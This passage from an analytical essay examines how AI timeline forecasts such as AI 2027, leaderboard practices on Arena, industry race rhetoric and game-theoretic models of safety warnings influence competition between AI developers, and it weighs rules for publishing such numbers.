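Readers disagreed about what that answer showed. One commenter thought the scenario had completely failed, because the White House still saw a pause only as a handicap against China. Another thought that getting a vice president even to discuss a pause was a remarkable success for a single piece of writing. Vance was concerned about China before the scenario came out, so his answer is better evidence that he had noticed its warning than that it had made him more eager to compete.

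Zhang (2026) discussed the scenario in April in *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, as part of a debate over whether AI threatens humanity. The article presented the safer ending as a sign that more spending on oversight and safety research could delay or prevent the danger. It did not treat the American timetable as a reason for China to hurry.

### Has the scenario come true?

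If *AI 2027* had started the race it described, China should have begun to act as the scenario predicted. In the summer of 2026, its forecasters estimated that AI had advanced at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, but "China Wakes Up", a development predicted for the middle of that year, had apparently not happened. They had seen no sign that the government had merged the country's AI projects or made computing power a top priority, though they cautioned that they are not experts on China.

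The near-match on speed doesn't show that the forecast was self-fulfilling. Companies were already building larger data centers when it came out, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted general AI within five years.

The forecasts behind AI 2027 have moved both later and earlier since it was published. Kokotajlo's median for general AI was 2028 when the scenario appeared, a year later than the date in its title, and moved to about 2030 by the end of 2025. In April 2026 he moved his median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons for the April changes were faster growth in METR's task lengths and the popularity of AI coding tools. Both medians moved slightly earlier again in the summer.

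Few readers followed these changes. Lifland told AXRP that the title had drawn more attention to the date than the team expected, and that some people were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the team's median forecast. The scenario showed a course of events the team considered likely, while the median also allowed for wars, market crashes and other delays. Journalists attributed Lifland's forecasts to Kokotajlo, although the website put Lifland's name beside the graph.

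In the summer update, the group also changed what it was forecasting. It now gives dates on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. The forecast is conditional, so it can remain correct even if it alarms a government into acting. But if a government does act, nobody will be able to check the date. Readers may also drop the condition and take the date as a prediction of what will happen.

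### The charge of feeding a race

The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* lists both texts as scenarios that "hyperstition the race", meaning that they help to create it by describing it. *AI 2027* had already addressed this objection in a footnote. It says that some people mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that the scenario does not do this: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass".

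A well-intentioned forecast can still have effects the forecaster doesn't want. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that Kokotajlo may have left OpenAI over safety and still share most of its assumptions. It adds that companies that need billions of dollars have a strong incentive to tell compelling stories about superintelligence, and that sincere people can absorb those stories. On this view, a warning that AI will soon be powerful enough to end humanity also signals to investors that it will soon be extremely valuable.

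The AI Futures Project gave a fuller answer in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, which it describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*First look*, 2026). The group is now openly describing a future in the hope of bringing it about, an aim its footnote had disclaimed. Semafor reported that people who want faster AI development had already criticized the plan.

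*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2040* both forecast superintelligence around 2030 if nobody intervenes. Aschenbrenner used that date to argue for beating China, and the AI Futures Project used it to argue for a deal with China. The date makes both policies seem more urgent, but it doesn't by itself determine which one a reader will prefer.

### Whether to publish short timelines

By late 2026, some of the shortest timelines came from the leaders of AI companies. In October, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected general AI within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of a "minimal" version before 2028 at over 50%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on Metaculus also shortened over the years, from about 50 years away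 to about five, counting from 2025.

The best argument for publishing independent forecasts is that AI companies already plan around their own expectations. If outsiders kept quiet, the companies would know about as much as before and everyone else would know less. Published dates can also help people coordinate safety research and regulation. Lifland thinks that people who came to AI safety through *AI 2027* may have a clearer idea of the danger than those who came another way. Sarma and colleagues argue that even if the date is too early, plans for a difficult scenario are often useful in an easier one.

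Opponents can point to the poor record of such forecasts. A study of 95 predictions about AI, cited in the RAND report, found that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and of past failed predictions. If 2027 passes without general AI, people may take the next warning less seriously, even though the authors never thought it more likely than not to arrive that year. Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher quoted in the *Science and Technology Daily* article, objects that presenting AI as a technology that will decide humanity's fate can redirect money and political attention. The article contrasts such distant risks with present ones, such as biased algorithms and surveillance.

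Forecasters and AI companies may also reinforce each other's mistakes. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave some weight to the views of company researchers who expected automated AI research even sooner than it did. That is reasonable, since those researchers know about unreleased models. But they also read the group's forecasts, and the group's forecasters have spoken at OpenAI. If each side treats the other's confidence as independent evidence, both can become more certain without learning anything new.

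Other researchers doubt that the arrival date matters so much. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organizations will determine how fast AI changes the world. Many AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay between AI being able to do work and AI replacing the people who do it, since the survey's two dates are 69 years apart. If so, being six months ahead when general AI arrives would be a much smaller advantage than Vance suggested, and slow work such as reforming institutions would still have time to take effect.

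The view that AI will be adopted gradually weakens the case for racing to build it more than the case for publishing forecasts. A company that expects a decade of gradual adoption after general AI arrives has less reason to skip a few months of testing to get there first, even if it believes the date is near. Forecasts are most likely to encourage a race when they combine an early date with a claim that whoever gets there first will win everything. There is much less evidence for that claim than for the trends used to calculate the date.

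## Who shapes the published numbers, and what other rules of publication would do

AI companies react to rankings and forecasts, but they also choose which models to submit for ranking, which test results to publish and what to tell governments about their rivals. A company that expects a high rank to bring in customers has a reason to try to raise its rank directly, as well as to improve its model.

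### Testing 27 versions and publishing one

In early 2025, companies could test unreleased models on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, without telling voters whose models they were. Arena published a score only for the version that a company later released. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tracked these models from January to March and counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from any university. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena. They began the study after noticing that voters saw Cohere's model less often than models from larger companies.

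A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score gains an advantage even if the versions are identical, because every score depends partly on luck. If the typical error is 10 points, the better of two identical models will score about 6 points too high on average, the best of 10 about 15 points too high and the best of 27 about 20. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that this difference was within the expected noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a company that published only the higher score would have ranked above those four models by luck.

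It is unclear how much companies gain in practice. Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the gain, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replied that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions would vary. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new people vote on the released model.

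Arena is probably right about luck, since fresh votes correct a lucky score. But a company also learns from private testing which version voters like best, and fresh votes don't remove that advantage. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model that Singh and colleagues submitted, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097. Arena considers this kind of selection useful because it helps companies find their best models, but it does so only if the answers that win votes are also the most useful ones.

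Meta's Llama 4 entry is a reason for doubt, because it was a version customized to appeal to human voters, and Arena had to add the downloadable version separately. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made the customization clearer. Willison was disappointed by Arena's first reply to the study because it didn't address companies' ability to test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

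A high score also brings a company more data. Arena shows the best models more often, to give visitors better answers, and companies can collect the questions that visitors ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge. If even part of the gain carries over to real votes, the leaderboard has a small bandwagon effect, because a high score brings data that helps the company score well next time, even if no customer or investor looks at the ranking.

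Arena has since changed some of its rules. Since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has labeled a model's score "preliminary" if the company tested the model anonymously before release. It removes the label once enough new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a permanent public record of every score and a limit on hidden tests, such as three at a time.

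In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a way to remove the benefit of submitting extra copies of a model without limiting their number. Each company would also rank its own models. If the votes put them in a different order, all the models involved would get the lowest of their scores. If Cohere had ranked the copy that scored 1052 above the one that scored 1069, both would have got 1052. If it had ranked them the other way round, the higher-scoring copy would have kept its 1069, but Cohere could have got the same score by submitting that copy alone. The rule wouldn't stop a company from choosing the version that voters find most charming.

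### Dishonest votes

Companies could also tamper with the voting. Arena hides the models' names, but in *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) could identify open-weight models from their answers with over 80% precision. A dishonest voter can help a model that isn't in the comparison by voting against its close competitors. A voter can also help a model by asking questions in a language it handles unusually well and then voting honestly.

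Fleisig and colleagues tried these methods on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes could move many models up two or three places, and combining methods could move a model up as many as 45 places. They don't report that any company has done this. They added the votes directly to the data, so they didn't have to get past the filter for suspicious voters that Arena introduced in September 2025.

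Rankings based on tests have a similar weakness. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats such a ranking as an election in which each set of questions votes for the models that answer it best. A company can "bribe" a voter by training its model on those questions. In the worst case, no efficient method can find the cheapest set of bribes, but a company with a large budget doesn't need to find it. Keeping the questions secret is a better defense than this difficulty, and in October 2026 Artificial Analysis gave more weight to tests with unpublished questions or answers.

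### Forecasting one's own defeat

A forecast of defeat can also help the side that is predicted to lose. An hour before voting ended in Israel's election of April 9, 2019, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu released a video saying that turnout was 61% among his opponents' supporters and only 42% among his own, and that his party would lose unless this changed. Israelis call such appeals "Gevald" campaigns, after a Yiddish cry of alarm.

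*Calling “Gevald”* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2024) reports six studies, with 1,889 participants, of when ordinary people make such forecasts. In most of them, Americans chose between blue and green. They knew they would vote again three days later and earn an extra dollar if they chose the more popular color. After the first vote, they could send a forecast of the result to a few people who had picked the same color.

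In one experiment, people who could simply state a forecast predicted on average that their color would get 62% of the vote, and only 4% predicted that it would lose. Another group had to complete a sentence warning that if the reader didn't help, the color's share would "go down to" some number. Their average forecast was 38%, and 84% predicted a loss, although one reader out of about 100 could hardly change the share that much. When people could choose between "go up to" and "go down to", 19% of those who sent a message chose "go down to". In a hypothetical election between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, 28% did.

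These experiments measured what people write, and Yechiam and Zeif say it is unclear whether the Israeli campaigns changed anyone's vote. But the results suggest that people make much gloomier forecasts when they are pleading for help, which is a reason to be careful with forecasts from anyone who is asking for something.

### Telling governments that the lead is in danger

People who warn governments about AI often predict that a country will lose its lead unless it acts. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wrote, "If the United States does not act, it will likely lose its leadership position". The commission expected China to take the lead within a decade. Two years later, Schmidt founded a company developing AI attack drones, according to Responsible Statecraft, which quotes the report.

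Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects more examples. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale AI's chief executive ran a full-page newspaper advertisement saying America must win "the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests that included faster data center construction and looser copyright rules for training data.

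Companies use the same argument against regulation. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) described companies using it against antitrust and privacy rules. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Andreessen Horowitz also took part in a $150 million investment in Arena, announced in January 2026. It now owns part of a company that publishes evidence on who leads in AI, a question it raises in its lobbying. There is no evidence that it has influenced Arena's rankings.

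Transformer has connections too, and discloses that its main funder also paid for two research groups that, by its account, helped shape Biden's policy on chip exports. A company can believe its own warnings even when it profits from them. Anthropic and Nvidia both use the race argument, but on opposite sides of the debate over chip controls.

Companies describe their position more favorably to customers and investors. Meta entered a model designed to win votes, and DeepSeek published benchmarks that made its V4 Pro look much closer to the frontier than it did in CAISI's evaluation. There is less evidence about what companies tell investors, because most of those conversations are private.

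An American company can say, without contradicting itself, that it leads its domestic rivals and that the country's lead over China is disappearing. A company seeking government help benefits most from reporting a small lead, because a large lead would make help seem unnecessary and a hopeless position would make it seem wasted. Such companies are therefore likely to publish estimates that make the contest look closer than it is. In most of the models of safety spending, competitors take fewer precautions when they believe the contest is close.

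### When a safety warning speeds up a rival

A company can also reveal its position by warning about a danger. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software and started a project to help defenders fix them. Rivals learned at the same time that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

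Ding models this problem with two laboratories. If one finds verifiable evidence of a danger, it can publish a warning or keep quiet. The other sees whether there is a warning and decides whether to speed up its research. The warning proves that the danger exists but doesn't show how advanced the first laboratory is, so the rival has to guess.

In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories that find such evidence are advanced. A rival that speeds up loses 3 units, plus another 3 from the added risk once it knows that the danger is real. It gains 10 if the first laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise. So after a warning, speeding up is worthwhile only if there is at least a 60% chance that the warning came from an advanced laboratory.

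The first laboratory gains 4 from issuing a warning, partly because defenders make an accident less likely and partly because it receives an outside reward. Preparing the warning reduces its payoff by 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3, because it has a valuable lead to protect, and a less advanced one loses 1.

If the rival never reacts to warnings, both kinds of laboratory publish whenever the cost is below 4. Advanced laboratories then issue 70% of warnings, so the rival would do better to speed up. If the rival always speeds up after a warning, advanced laboratories publish only when the cost is below 1, and the others only when it is below 3. The advanced laboratories' share of warnings falls to 44%, and the rival would do better not to speed up. The two sides settle between these two cases, with the rival speeding up after 61% of warnings. Advanced laboratories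 stay silent more often than the others because they lose more when the rival speeds up.

The table shows this case, then the effects of a larger reward and of a confidential channel:

| | Benefit of 4 | Benefit of 7 | Benefit of 4, plus a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger they find | 18% | 33% | 31% (21% publicly) |
| Other laboratories that report a danger they find | 28% | 50% | 33% |
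| Public warnings that come from advanced laboratories | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

A larger subsidy produces more warnings, but it also makes the rival speed up in response to more of them. If the rival didn't change its behavior, the subsidy would lead so many advanced laboratories to issue warnings that speeding up would become clearly profitable. The rival therefore speeds up more often, which keeps some of these laboratories silent. In the example, raising the benefit from 4 to 7 turns a small reduction in accident risk into a small increase. Someone who checked only how accurate the warnings were and how advanced the laboratories issuing them were would notice almost no change. A modest subsidy does help, and the risk is lowest at a benefit of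 about 2.5.

In Ding's model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident when laboratories get no outside reward for them. A laboratory whose only benefit is a lower chance of an accident wouldn't issue a warning that raised that chance by provoking a rival. Publicity weakens this guarantee because it rewards the laboratory for warning, as a subsidy would. If Altman was right that Anthropic's announcement was good marketing, Anthropic's decision to make it is weaker evidence that the announcement made the world safer.

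The confidential channel in the table lets a laboratory warn defenders of a danger without the rival knowing, but it gives only two-thirds of the protection that a public warning does. If the rival often reacted to public warnings, advanced laboratories would use the confidential channel instead. Public warnings would then come mostly from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have little reason to hurry. The rival therefore reacts to only 8% of public warnings, and more laboratories of both kinds report what they find.

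These numbers are invented. Ding says no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published summaries of benchmark scores, so its rivals didn't have to infer its progress from the warning alone.

The model also assumes that the rival can still catch up. In the patent-race model by Shao and colleagues, a firm's breakthrough encourages a rival by showing that the goal is achievable, but also discourages the rival by showing that the firm is further ahead. If the discouragement is stronger, advanced laboratories have the most reason to announce their progress. A silent laboratory may therefore be ahead or behind, depending on how easily rivals can close a gap.

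### Bans on late polls

Many countries ban the publication of polls shortly before or during an election. The evidence doesn't show that these bans make elections neutral. Withholding the result from French overseas voters raised turnout, but withholding close polls from Swiss voters would probably have lowered it. Results from India suggest that a ban there helps the leading parties. Voters can also get around a ban by getting polls from foreign media, as they did in France in 2017.

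In AI, a ban would have to cover the weeks before a decision, such as a summit or a vote on a law. It could keep one surprising model release from dominating the debate, and it would briefly weaken all four effects among investors and the public. It would have little effect on AI companies, which can test each other's released models. These brief benefits would also come with a serious drawback, because officials would still have private estimates and could leak the ones that suited them, as they did during the missile gap, while everyone else had less evidence to challenge those estimates.

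### Ranges, absolute scores and delays

Publishing a range of plausible ranks for each model would be easier. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model is first on Arena. Since January 2026, Arena has shown the best and worst rank that each model could plausibly have. This should weaken any bandwagon effect that comes from narrowly finishing first, like the one in French elections. But Arena still gives every model its own rank and sorts the list by it, so journalists can still name a single winner in a headline.

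Publishing ranges hardly reduces accountability, because readers get more information, but it could strengthen the closeness effect. If four companies' ranges all include first place, each company learns that a little more effort might put it on top.

A testing company could instead report what each model can do without comparing it to others, for instance that it completes half of a fixed set of hacking tasks. Bandwagon and discouragement effects depend on relative position, so both should weaken. But anyone could recreate the ranking by putting two such reports side by side. Broad grades would make this harder, since models with 60 and 54 points could both get a B, but buyers would lose detail they need. Reports of absolute progress also feed into timeline forecasts, so they could still lead all developers to move faster.

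Delaying publication would mainly weaken the closeness effect and investors' sudden reactions. If rankings came out six months late and the follower was six months behind, the newest ranking would show the leader at roughly the level the follower had already reached, and few companies would declare a code red over that. But customers would choose from an outdated list, and companies that wanted to slow down together would find it harder to trust each other. Ely and colleagues' work on contests also suggests that withholding early results can make competitors work harder.

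A much shorter delay is easier to justify. Arena would remove most of the luck from private testing if it waited for enough votes on the released model before ranking it, and customers would get the rank only a few days or weeks later. The "preliminary" label is a milder measure, because readers still see the score while votes are coming in.

### Confidential reports to governments

A government could require companies to report dangerous capabilities and test results to an agency that keeps them secret. This would weaken the closeness effect among companies, because rivals wouldn't learn how near they were. In Ding's example, secrecy matters even more when reporting is compulsory. If every laboratory that found a danger had to publish it, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would speed up after every warning. Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside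 evaluator keep confidential records of mandatory tests and compare them with companies' voluntary announcements.

But governments can also race on secret information, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. A confidential report that China had nearly caught up could prompt a similar programme, and outsiders couldn't point out mistakes in the report. An agency that wanted its country's companies to win might also keep quiet about a dangerous model.

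Publishing the full reports a few years later would let outsiders check whether the agency had been accurate and honest, but too late to change the decisions based on them. It would do even less to reassure other countries. China couldn't read what American companies told Washington, and might assume the American lead was larger than the public figures showed.
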